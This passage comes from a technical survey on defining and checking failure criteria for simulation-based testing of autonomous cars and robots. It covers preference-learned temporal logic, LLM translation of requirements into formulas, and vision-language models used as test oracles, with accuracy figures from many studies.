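The two baselines are standard ways of learning preferences, and they did almost as well on these pairs. They did much worse when one drive in a pair broke the stop-sign rule. After training on one participant's comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the lawful drive higher in 40 percent of such pairs and the support vector machine in 31 percent, both below the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding 50 pairs with an unlawful drive to the training data raised these figures to 87 and 100 percent. The weighted formula scores 100 percent by construction.

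That guarantee is also a limitation for testers, because if a bad run satisfies the formula, no number of comparisons will make it count as a failure. Participants also chose the lawful drive they preferred, and their preferences may have little to do with which drive was closer to an accident. The study did not use the learned weights to guide a falsifier, so their value for that purpose is untested.

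Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replaced random sampling with an exact optimisation method and extended the approach to rankings and demonstrations. They learned weights from three Formula 1 races at Monza and predicted the finishing order of a fourth. With retired cars included, the new method ordered 85.3 percent of pairs correctly, compared with an average of 78.8 percent for random sampling. A formula can fit past judgements closely even when it is missing a condition. Leaving out the lap-time condition improved the fit to the earlier races from 85.3 to 90.2 percent, but accuracy in the fourth fell to 64.7 percent.

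A formula may be unable to represent some preferences, whatever its weights. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that for one set of four runs, the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Two of these runs have a large margin on one condition and a tiny one on the other, and no weights can rank both above the two more balanced runs. Writing the same formula twice with "or" between the copies makes all 24 rankings possible without changing any verdict. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but makes no new rankings possible. A tester who sees poor accuracy should check whether the formula can produce the participants' rankings before blaming the participants.

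### Learning what is normal for the system

Testers can also avoid human labels by learning how the system usually behaves and looking for departures from that behaviour. Sharif and Marijan (2023), in *ReMAV*, recorded a simulated car driving normally on a straight road, at a pedestrian crossing and at a three-way junction. They trained two neural networks against each other, one to imitate the car and the other to distinguish the car's real actions from the imitations. The second network's output gives a reward that is high when an action looks typical of the car in a given situation.

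For each type of road, ReMAV sets a threshold two standard deviations below the mean reward. Whenever the reward falls below this threshold, ReMAV treats the car's behaviour as uncertain and adds slight noise to the camera image or to the movements of other road users.

| When the tool adds noise | Share of states disturbed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward below the threshold | 9.8% | 34.3% |
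| At random | 49.8% | 11% |
| Always | 100% | 11.2% |

The last row is odd, because constant noise also disturbs the moments that ReMAV would choose. Perhaps the extra noise changes the car's path so that it never reaches the situations it handles badly. Chance may also have played a large part. At the three-way junction, the car's off-road error rate was 19 percent with no noise and 1 percent when the tool constantly disturbed the other road users. Targeted noise may have a real advantage, but the figures are too erratic to estimate its size.

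ReMAV treats behaviour as normal if it is usual for this car, even if it is unsafe. If the car always follows too closely, tailgating will get a high reward and ReMAV won't disturb the car while it tailgates. Unusual moments can also be harmless. In the Foresee comparison described earlier, looking for near misses led to more collisions than looking for unusual camera images. ReMAV uses what it learns to decide when to disturb the car, and still counts only collisions and leaving the road as failures.

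### Mining a formula from labelled runs

When people have labelled whole runs as acceptable or unacceptable, a program can search for an STL formula that only the acceptable runs satisfy. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) treats the formula as a classifier of runs. The search often starts from a template with blanks, as in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to mobile networks.

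For example, the template might be G (gap ≥ c), with c to be learned from eight runs:

| Label | Smallest gap in each run (metres) |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 1.2 |
| Dangerous | 1.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 |

Setting c to 1.0 gets one run wrong, because the dangerous run at 1.6 metres passes. Setting c to 1.7 also gets one wrong, because the acceptable run at 1.2 metres fails. A tester can tell the program to treat missed dangers as worse than false alarms. No value of c separates all eight runs, which suggests that the labels depend on something else, such as speed. The program can use that factor only if the template includes it.

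An engineer can read a learned formula and reject it, which is hard to do with a neural network, and a falsifier can use the formula's robustness directly. Newer methods reduce the need for a template. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) searches a space in which formulas with similar meanings lie close together, then uses a neural network to turn the best points back into formulas. The network sometimes produces an invalid formula, which the method gives a very low score.

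### When people disagree

Differences between annotators limit what any of these methods can learn. In the 2023 study, Karagulle and colleagues asked each person the stop-sign questions twice to check their consistency, and every method predicted the less consistent people's answers less well. Learning separate weights for each person removes the need for people to agree, which suits a car that adapts to its owner. But a failure criterion usually has to apply to everyone, so someone must decide whose judgement counts. Du and Driggs-Campbell don't report how many people labelled their states or how often they agreed.

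People's judgements can also depend on their situation. Birchler and colleagues found that participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed, even though the car still steered itself. Testers should therefore keep the viewing conditions the same for everyone.

Asking people for reasons can make their answers more informative. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let people say that they preferred one clip of a racing game because the other was unsafe. One suggested weighting gives that answer a weight of 1 and a preference for any other reason 0.75. They trained a driving agent on the answers and found that including the reasons could make it safer, though it sometimes performed worse. The "unsafe" answers also give a tester some of the information needed to set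 a failure threshold, which comparisons alone don't provide.

### Unseen failures and classifier errors

Labels only cover the kinds of danger that appeared in the labelled runs. Du and Driggs-Campbell partly address this by collecting extra dangerous states and by giving the heuristic more weight when the network's uncertainty, σ², is high. But σ² can be small even when the network is wrong about a state unlike any in its training data, and the heuristic then gets little weight. Kazantzidis and colleagues first have a person drive in a learned simulator, where the person can safely show the system what a crash looks like. This widens the range of examples, but only to what the person thinks of trying.

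Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to estimate how often a mined formula's predictions will be wrong. Its standard form assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses runs from a different distribution. A falsifier is a particularly hard case because it keeps moving towards unfamiliar runs as it learns.

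The search also moves towards the classifier's mistakes, since a harmless state that the network rates as dangerous earns the same reward as a dangerous one. Du and Driggs-Campbell trained their network on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless states, which inflates its estimates. If only 1 percent of the states in a search are dangerous, an estimate of 0.9 from a network that was accurate on balanced data corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent. The ranking of individual states stays the same, but a tester who took a high μ to mean that a state is dangerous would get mostly false alarms.

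Keeping collision as the final failure criterion prevents such errors from creating false counterexamples, although they can still waste runs. It also excludes dangerous runs that end without a collision, which were a main reason for asking people. A tester who wants to include them could have people label the runs that the search rates highly, then retrain the network with those labels added. Kazantzidis and colleagues designed their method to avoid such repeated rounds because labelling takes so much of the user's time, and Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming. The best runs to show people are probably those that the network rates as very dangerous but that end without a collision, because each one reveals either a failure that the collision rule missed or an error in the network.

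## Language and vision models as writers and judges of failure criteria

Labelling runs takes a lot of people's time, and writing temporal logic takes training that most people lack. Testers have begun to hand both jobs to large language models and to vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. In the first case, the model writes a criterion once, as a formula or a piece of code, and the code then scores every run without the model. In the second, the model acts as the test oracle, watching each run and giving a verdict. (The tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues does neither, since it searches for counterexamples to a formula that someone has already written.)

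A wrong formula makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, so a tester can find and correct it. Mistakes by a model used as a judge are harder to identify because they can depend on the camera angle or the wording of the question.

### From a sentence to a formula

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give this formula as an example:

F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89)

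The formula could come from a sentence such as "within half an hour, the aircraft must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more". To produce it, a model has to pick the right signals, choose the operators, and convert half an hour, feet and knots into the simulator's seconds, metres and metres per second. Ye and colleagues have the model call small conventional programs to do the arithmetic. The model then assembles the formula as a tree, and software can check that the tree is well formed. Of the 28,880 English and Chinese requirements in their benchmark, 73 percent need at least one such calculation. They trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, which is useful when the requirements are confidential.

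Ambiguous language is harder to deal with than units. Say that a car must stop within 3 seconds whenever a pedestrian steps onto a crossing. Two reasonable formulas are

G (pedestrian is on the crossing → F[0,3] (speed < 0.1))

G (pedestrian enters the crossing → F[0,3] (speed < 0.1))

The first formula applies for as long as the pedestrian is on the crossing, and the second only at the moment of entry. Suppose the pedestrian takes 10 seconds to cross. The car stops at second 2, drives off at second 3 and doesn't stop again. This run violates the first formula, because at second 4 the pedestrian is still crossing and the car doesn't stop in the next 3 seconds. But it satisfies the second, so a falsifier using that formula wouldn't report that the car drove off with someone in front of it. Ye and colleagues faced the same problem with phrases like "rises above", and labelled them as events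 only where the requirement explicitly described a change.

### How often the translations are right

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Correct on one attempt | At least one of five correct |
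|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

About a quarter of the formulas were wrong. Only two had faulty syntax, so a syntax checker would have caught almost none of the errors. Thirty-two formulas left out part of the requirement. Twenty-three could be true even when the system had broken the requirement, which is the more dangerous kind of error in falsification.

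Two of the 15 requirements produced about two fifths of the wrong formulas, and both are short. One permits a manual override except while either of two special conditions is active. A typical wrong answer, slightly simplified, was

G (neither condition is active → override is permitted)

This formula places no restriction on the system while a condition is active, so a system that always permits the override passes. The implication should be reversed, so that if the override is permitted, neither condition is active. Under the other requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. Models often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

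Asking for several translations helps only if someone can recognise the right one. Agreement between attempts doesn't reliably show which one is right. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of the six models but repeated its translations least often, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would write failure criteria. The study used linear temporal logic, which has no seconds or numerical thresholds. The models could also make up their own names for the conditions, but a falsifier's formula has to use the signals that the simulator records. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when a translation must link its terms to a concrete world. Some benchmarks skip this step. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), for example, uses 112 industrial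 requirements but replaces their conditions with placeholders such as "Prop1".

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows that the automatic checks reveal little about whether a formula has the right meaning when the model also has to work out from context what the words refer to. Of its system's outputs, 93.7 percent were well formed and 86.2 percent were also possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8 percent had the right meaning. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the meaning right 15.4 percent of the time. A current model would very likely score higher, but a tester would still need a way to tell which well-formed formulas are right.

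### Checking the meaning of a formula

Researchers usually compare a translation with a human-written reference formula. Comparing the text is too strict, because "always A" and "never not A" mean the same thing. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) therefore uses the program Spot to check whether two formulas accept exactly the same runs. Ye and colleagues compare the formula trees, allowing small numerical differences, and add human checks because a correct formula can have a different tree. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses language models to judge equivalence, because a correct translation may name things differently, in which case a formal tool cannot compare the formulas.

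A tester translating a new requirement has no reference formula to compare the result with, but can test it on example runs instead. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* supplies runs that should satisfy each requirement and runs that should violate it, and checks whether the translated formula holds on the first set and fails on the second.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose using runs to settle ambiguity. Their tool, REACT, has a language model write several possible readings of a requirement in a restricted form of English. Formal analysis then finds where the readings differ and produces a scenario showing the difference, which the user accepts or rejects. For the pedestrian crossing, it could show the car driving off at second 3. Most people could judge that at once, unlike the STL formulas that Siu and colleagues'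 participants often misjudged. The approach seems promising, but Mavridou and colleagues present it as an idea and report no accuracy figures. Comparing the readings also won't reveal a condition that all of them leave out.

### Evidence from software specifications

Ordinary programs are easier to test against a specification than cars are, so software allows a more thorough check of the specifications that models write. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, a language-model agent had to formally specify the valid inputs and correct outputs in the language of Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs. The agent could run Verus and revise its specification, within a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes.

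Agarwal and colleagues then made the specifications executable and ran them on hidden tests, an average of about 230 per problem. The tests included valid inputs and correct outputs, which a specification should accept, and invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which it should reject. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. In one example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the number is 20 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a specification that accepts any position holding a 20 approves two wrong answers as well as the right one.

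| Agent's model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the two columns matters for falsification. Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they shouldn't. A tester who tries a generated criterion only on good runs would approve all of these faulty specifications. The low scores in the bottom three rows are at least partly due to many of those specifications not compiling.

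A model that can solve a problem may still fail to specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

GPT-5.3-Codex also reviewed its own specifications and approved 49 (26 percent) of the 191 that had proved wrong when run. A different model might be stricter, but this is still a good reason to run a generated criterion on examples instead of relying on a model's review. I expect models to do worse on a requirement like "drive considerately near cyclists", which lacks the exact statement and plentiful tests that come with a contest problem.

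### Generated cost functions

A language model can also write the function that guides the search. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LD-Scene*, let a tester describe a dangerous situation in ordinary words, such as another vehicle overtaking the tested car and hitting it. GPT-4o then does the following:

1. It rates the request as weak, medium or strong, based on words like "gentle" or "forceful".
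2. It chooses weights for the parts of the cost function, between 0 and 1 for a weak request, 1 and 10 for a medium one, and 10 and 100 for a strong one.
3. It completes a code template by adding a term for the requested kind of collision.

A test program runs the function's code and sends any error message to GPT-4o, which repairs the code. The finished function guides a diffusion model, which generates the movements of the other vehicles by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Other terms in the function discourage vehicles from leaving the road or hitting bystanders.

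Peng and colleagues tested a simple rule-based driver in scenes from nuScenes. The attacking vehicle hit the tested car in 40.8 percent of scenarios, compared with 1.3 percent when the diffusion model ran without guidance. The generated function clearly increased collisions. Two earlier methods, AdvSim and Strive, reached 24.7 and 22.7 percent, but they also generate traffic differently, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o wrote a better cost function than an engineer would have. The attacking vehicle also hit bystanders in 4.9 percent of scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for AdvSim and Strive.

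Control over intensity worked only partly. Weak requests led to collisions in 30.6 percent of scenarios, medium ones in 40.8 percent and strong ones in 39.3 percent, although vehicles accelerated harder after strong requests.

The repair step catches code that produces an error, but code that rewards the wrong manoeuvre can run without one. Suppose a tester asks for a cut-in and the generated function rewards any small distance between the cars. Tailgating would score just as well, and the search might return rear-end collisions. These would still be real collisions, so the mistake wouldn't create false failures, but the tester might wrongly conclude that the car had been tested against cut-ins. The function also doesn't account for who causes a collision, so the tester still has to filter out those the car couldn't have avoided.

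### Models that watch the run

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models as test oracles for simulated robot arms. The model receives video frames in order and the robot's instruction, such as "Pick up the orange", and outputs "Successful" or "Failure". The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 videos of four tasks, half of them successes, and repeated the experiment ten times. They had dropped four open-source models after a pilot test because those models classified every video as a success.

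Precision here is the share of runs judged successful that were successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the model recognised. A tester mainly needs to know how many failures the judge mistakes for successes. Because half of the videos were failures, the last two columns can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge and task | Precision | Recall | Failures judged successful | Successes judged failed |
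|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, move near | 84% | 25% | 5% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, pick up | 78% | 54% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, put in | 98% | 74% | 2% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1, put on | 96% | 75% | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, move near | 56% | 73% | 57% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick up | 61% | 84% | 54% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, put in | 78% | 65% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, put on | 67% | 87% | 42% | 13% |

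GPT-4.1 passes few failed runs but rejects many good ones, and a falsifier would report each of these good runs as a counterexample. How much these false counterexamples matter depends on how rare real failures are. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem, and on two tasks it passes more than half of the failed runs. Both models judged runs successful when the robot almost finished the task, made the right movements without completing a step, or handled the wrong object. In one case, the robot put a Coca-Cola can in a basket instead of a Pepsi can.

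The models' confidence was little help in picking out doubtful answers for a person to review. On average, GPT-4.1 gave its success-or-failure answers a probability of about 98 percent or more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its answers practically 100 percent. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error never exceeded 0.31 and was close to zero for GPT-4.1 on two of the tasks.

A verdict costs about 3 cents and takes about 7 seconds. Judging 10,000 runs one after another would cost about $300 and take about 19 hours, or less time if several calls run in parallel. This is cheaper than paying people to watch the videos, but much slower than evaluating a formula.

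### Accuracy across different robots

A judge that works on one robot may not work on another. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. It scores each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it accepts, so guessing scores 0.50.

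| Detector | Type | Mean over all sources | Assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
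| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best detector is wrong about once in four attempts. The VISOR results average 0.75 for GPT-4.1 and 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same scale, so the two studies' results are fairly close.

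Detectors built to find robot failures did worse than the general models they were based on, although for two of the five the difference was tiny. A published score can hide this, as with RoboFAC-7B. Its reported accuracy was 80.6 percent, but 79.7 percent of the test examples were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On the FailBench examples from its own source, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

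The assembly tasks were the hardest of the real-robot sources. Success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. No detector scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, and Gemma reached only 0.61 in a later rerun.

When the evidence was unclear, the stronger models tended to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it often mentioned the doubtful point, but Gemma still labelled the run a success. In one video the robot drops an apple before reaching the bowl, yet the reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, some grapes look held from one camera angle but are plainly on the table from the other two, and Gemma based its answer on the first. These are informal observations about one model. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since Gemma's wrong answers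 came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

The most useful remedy was to show the judge only the area needed to decide the outcome. A model first looked at four frames and drew a box around that area. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, so testers should try it on their own robot before adopting it. Combining judges, which Saurabh and colleagues suggest, helped little here. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost.

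### Rewording the instruction

A judge's verdict should depend on what the robot did, not on how someone phrased the task. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Some paraphrases changed a word or the sentence structure. Others switched between describing an action ("put the cup on the plate") and a goal ("the cup should be on the plate").

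Rewording alone could substantially change the model's score for the robot's progress, even turning a failure into a success. The problem was widespread among proprietary and open-source models, and grew as the paraphrases differed more from the original. *GridWM-Judge* describes similar instability when the evidence is reordered or the scene is drawn differently. It suggests that the models may not reliably track how each action changes the scene.

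Newer models may do better on all of these tests. The FailBench comparison includes Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, which are more recent than the judges in VISOR but are not the strongest models of late 2026. Jeung and colleagues found that neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the instability. Models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much more stable. However, a stable model isn't necessarily accurate, since a detector that labels nearly everything a failure, as RoboFAC-7B does, would hardly ever change its verdict.

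A falsifier usually keeps the instruction fixed, so the tester would never see this problem during a search. As a simple precaution, the tester can have the model judge each counterexample again with several wordings of the instruction and set aside any counterexample whose verdict changes. With five wordings and 100 counterexamples, this would cost about $15 at VISOR's prices.

### What a judge can assess, and what a tester can inspect

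A judge is useful mainly because it can apply criteria that nobody knows how to write as a formula. A tester can ask whether a robot folded a shirt neatly, or whether a car drove considerately around a cyclist, without first deciding which quantities to measure. A judge can also work from ordinary video of a real robot, without a simulator to supply object positions.

Models are still weak at fine judgements of quality, though. Saurabh and colleagues asked their models to rate successful runs as high, medium or low quality, and only 19 to 48 percent of the ratings were right, depending on the model and task. The models often missed hesitation, vibration and slight collisions. So these models probably couldn't be trusted to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded, even though a model could do so in principle.

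A formula is usually the better choice when the simulator already records the information needed to judge failure. Contact is hard to see in a video, but a simulator computes it at every step, so "the peg is at least 20 mm into the hole" is an easy condition to write. Some real robots also record forces that would help, but FailBench's detectors don't use them. *Better Reward Models for Robots* makes the similar point that, when training robots by reinforcement learning, a hand-written reward takes more work than a general-purpose vision-language model but often performs better.

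A formula is also much easier to inspect than a judge. An engineer can see that it requires a gap of half a metre, try it on stored runs, and change the number if it is wrong. The engineer can change a judge's prompt, but can't be sure what else will change with it. The judge's explanation may not help either, as the apple in the bowl shows. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, an update could also change the failure criterion between tests.

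A vision model can instead supply individual conditions for a formula. Mavridou and colleagues do this for a rover that must reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. CLIP compares each camera image with short captions for "on the path" and "at the cone", and a condition counts as true when the similarity exceeds 0.4. A temporal logic formula specifies the order of events. This keeps the requirement readable, and an engineer can test the cone condition separately on labelled pictures. If h is the similarity minus 0.4, the condition can also be written as h ≥ 0, the form used in STL, so h could in principle provide a robustness score for the search. But vision-language models still perform poorly on complex spatial relationships, so a condition like "too close to the cyclist" would be much less reliable than "there is a cone in view".

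## Checking a failure criterion before trusting its results

A tester can check a failure criterion much as an engineer checks a pressure gauge, by trying it on cases where the right answer is already known. The procedure is the same for a formula, a hand-written cost function or a vision model:

1. Run the criterion on runs known to be good and runs known to be bad.
2. Plant near misses on both sides of each threshold.
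3. Count the vacuous passes, in which the situation that the requirement covers never arose.
4. Move each threshold slightly and see how many verdicts change.
5. Have people review a sample of the passes as well as the failures.
6. Replay every counterexample independently.

The first four steps need only a modest number of ordinary runs, so a tester can do them before paying for a long search.

### Runs with a known answer

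Recorded human driving is a convenient source of good runs, because the cars that collected it didn't crash. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, used it to expose a fault in a common collision check for planners. The check draws the scene from above on a grid of half-metre squares and marks every square that a vehicle or pedestrian occupies. A car can share a square with a parked van without touching it, so the check reported collisions in about 2 percent of the human drives. In the case Zhai and colleagues illustrate, a grid of 0.1-metre squares correctly showed no collision.

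That error is large compared with the differences researchers use the check to measure. Two percent of the 4,819 test samples is about 96 samples, while two of the planners in the study differed by two or three.

To get runs that are known to be bad, a tester can set up collisions that are certain to happen, such as a car driving at 20 metres per second into the back of one doing 10. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) started from collisions like this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and changed the angle, speed and distance in small steps. After each run, they checked whether the 3D boxes around the two road users had overlapped and compared the result with CARLA's own collision detector. In 36 hours they found 473 scenarios, of ten types, in which the boxes overlapped but the detector reported nothing. In one, the corner of the car hits a bicycle's rear wheel and the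 bicycle topples over. CARLA's developers confirmed the faults.

An existing tool called DriveFuzz, which starts from harmless scenarios, found only 12 such cases in the same time with the same second check. The detector's blind spots are therefore easy to overlook in ordinary testing, but they can be dense where they occur. When the car clipped the corner of a bicycle ahead of it, 41 percent of the scenarios that Fu and colleagues generated were collisions that the detector ignored. A falsifier that relied on the detector would record each of these crashes as a pass. (Overlapping boxes only approximate contact, since a box around a bicycle is mostly air, so anyone who copies the method should look at some of the overlaps.)

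The number of known runs limits what this step can establish. If a criterion passes all of 100 good runs, its false-alarm rate could still be about 3 percent, because a criterion with that rate would raise no false alarms in 100 runs about one time in twenty. If it passes all of 1,000 good runs, its false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3 percent.

### Near misses on both sides of a threshold

A criterion can classify every clear case correctly and still be wrong near its threshold, where a falsifier spends much of its search. The tester can write short trajectories near the threshold by hand, without a simulator. If a requirement has several conditions, each one needs a case on either side of its limit. The table gives such cases for the near mid-air collision rule, whose limits are 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The last column shows the mistaken formula that requires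 both separations at all times.

| Horizontal | Vertical | Right verdict | Mistaken formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 ft | 99 ft | Fail | Fail |
| 501 ft | 99 ft | Pass | Fail |
| 499 ft | 101 ft | Pass | Fail |
| 501 ft | 101 ft | Pass | Pass |

A tester who tried only a direct hit and two aircraft far apart in both directions would have approved the mistaken formula, because its error shows up in the middle two rows.

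Near misses should vary in duration too. CARLA updates its world 20 times a second by default, and a car at 20 metres per second moves one metre between updates. Two cars on crossing paths could come within half a metre of each other and separate between updates, so no recorded state would show it. To test a grid-based check, the tester can place a car at distances of 0.1 to 0.6 metres from an obstacle, in steps of 0.1 metres, and see which positions the check counts as contact.

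### Vacuous passes and moved thresholds

A tester can count vacuous passes only if the run's record shows whether the hazard appeared. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene. A car could therefore pass a pedestrian test on an empty street. The tester can detect such passes by logging the distance to the nearest road user of each kind at every step.

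Vacuous passes can weaken a result considerably. If 1,000 random runs all pass, the failure rate per run is probably below 0.3 percent. But if only 210 of those runs contained an encounter, about the share in the ship-navigation study, the failure rate per encounter could be as high as 1.4 percent.

A tester can change a threshold and rescore stored runs without running new simulations. When Zhai and colleagues enlarged the grid squares from 0.5 to 0.6 metres, the share of human drives in their validation set that were falsely counted as collisions rose from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. The grid size affected the collision count even though nobody had chosen it as a safety limit. A tester who finds that results depend this much on a value should either justify that value or report results for several.

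Random runs are better than a falsifier's output for checking how sensitive the results are to the threshold. Many falsifiers stop at the first counterexample, so the failures they return tend to lie just past the threshold. Loosening the threshold slightly can then turn nearly all of them into passes, simply because the search stopped there.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that 1,000 runs contain 10 true failures, and that a vision model judges them with 77 percent accuracy on both failures and good runs. (The best detector in FailBench averaged 77 percent across the two.) It flags about 8 of the failures. It also flags 23 percent of the 990 good runs, which is about 228, so only about 3 percent of its alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

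sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that fail, s is the share of failures that the judge catches and c is the share of good runs that it clears. Here p is 0.01, and s and c are both 0.77.

The table shows what happens with other judges and with a second or third check. The two middle rows use invented error rates.

| Check | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Alarms that are real | Failures missed |
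|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 77% right on both | 7.7 | 227.7 | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| Judge that leans towards "success" (catches 60%, clears 94%) | 6.0 | 59.4 | 9.2% | 4.0 |
| Stricter threshold for an alarm (catches 50%, clears 98%) | 5.0 | 19.8 | 20.2% | 5.0 |
| Two independent 77% judges must agree | 5.9 | 52.4 | 10.2% | 4.1 |
| Three independent 77% judges must agree | 4.6 | 12.0 | 27.5% | 5.4 |

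The second judge has the same average accuracy as the first, but its alarms are nearly three times as likely to be real. Average accuracy alone therefore does not predict how useful a judge will be. Every change that makes the alarms more trustworthy also leaves more failures undetected, and with three judges more than half are missed.

The bottom two rows are also optimistic, because real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues report that their three best detectors were all wrong on 134 of the 2,197 robot attempts. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all three would have been wrong on about 40. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 114 remain, and only 6 percent of the remaining alarms are real even if the second judge confirms every true failure. A second check of a different kind, such as the simulator's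 record of contact forces, is more likely to be wrong on different runs.

Counting the alarms doesn't reveal how many failures there were, either. A thousand good runs would produce 230 alarms on average. The ten failures raise that to about 235, but chance alone moves the count by about 13 in either direction.

For half of the alarms to be real, a judge that catches 77 percent of failures can wrongly flag only about 8 of the 990 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent. A guided search can make this easier by raising the proportion of runs that fail. If 100 of the 1,000 runs fail, 27 percent of the original judge's alarms are real. This assumes the search finds actual failures, not mistakes by the judge.

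### Reviewing passes as well as failures

People could review all 235 of the first judge's alarms and pick out the 7 or 8 true failures. That would leave about 2 failures among the 765 passes. If there are two, a random sample of 50 passes has only a 13 percent chance of containing either. Most of the review time is therefore better spent on passes that came close to a threshold or on which two checks disagreed. A small random sample is still worth reviewing because it may catch errors that nobody anticipated. The reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and the tester can include some known failures to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

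*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable way to label robot videos. Two AI models judged every video and agreed on 90.1 percent, and an expert settled the disagreements. People then checked a random sample of the agreed verdicts, equal to a tenth of the whole dataset, and concurred with 97 percent. Most of the other 3 percent are presumably mistakes that both models made, which a review of only the disagreements would have missed. If failures make up 1 percent of runs, even a 3 percent error rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every 10 true failures.

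### Replaying counterexamples

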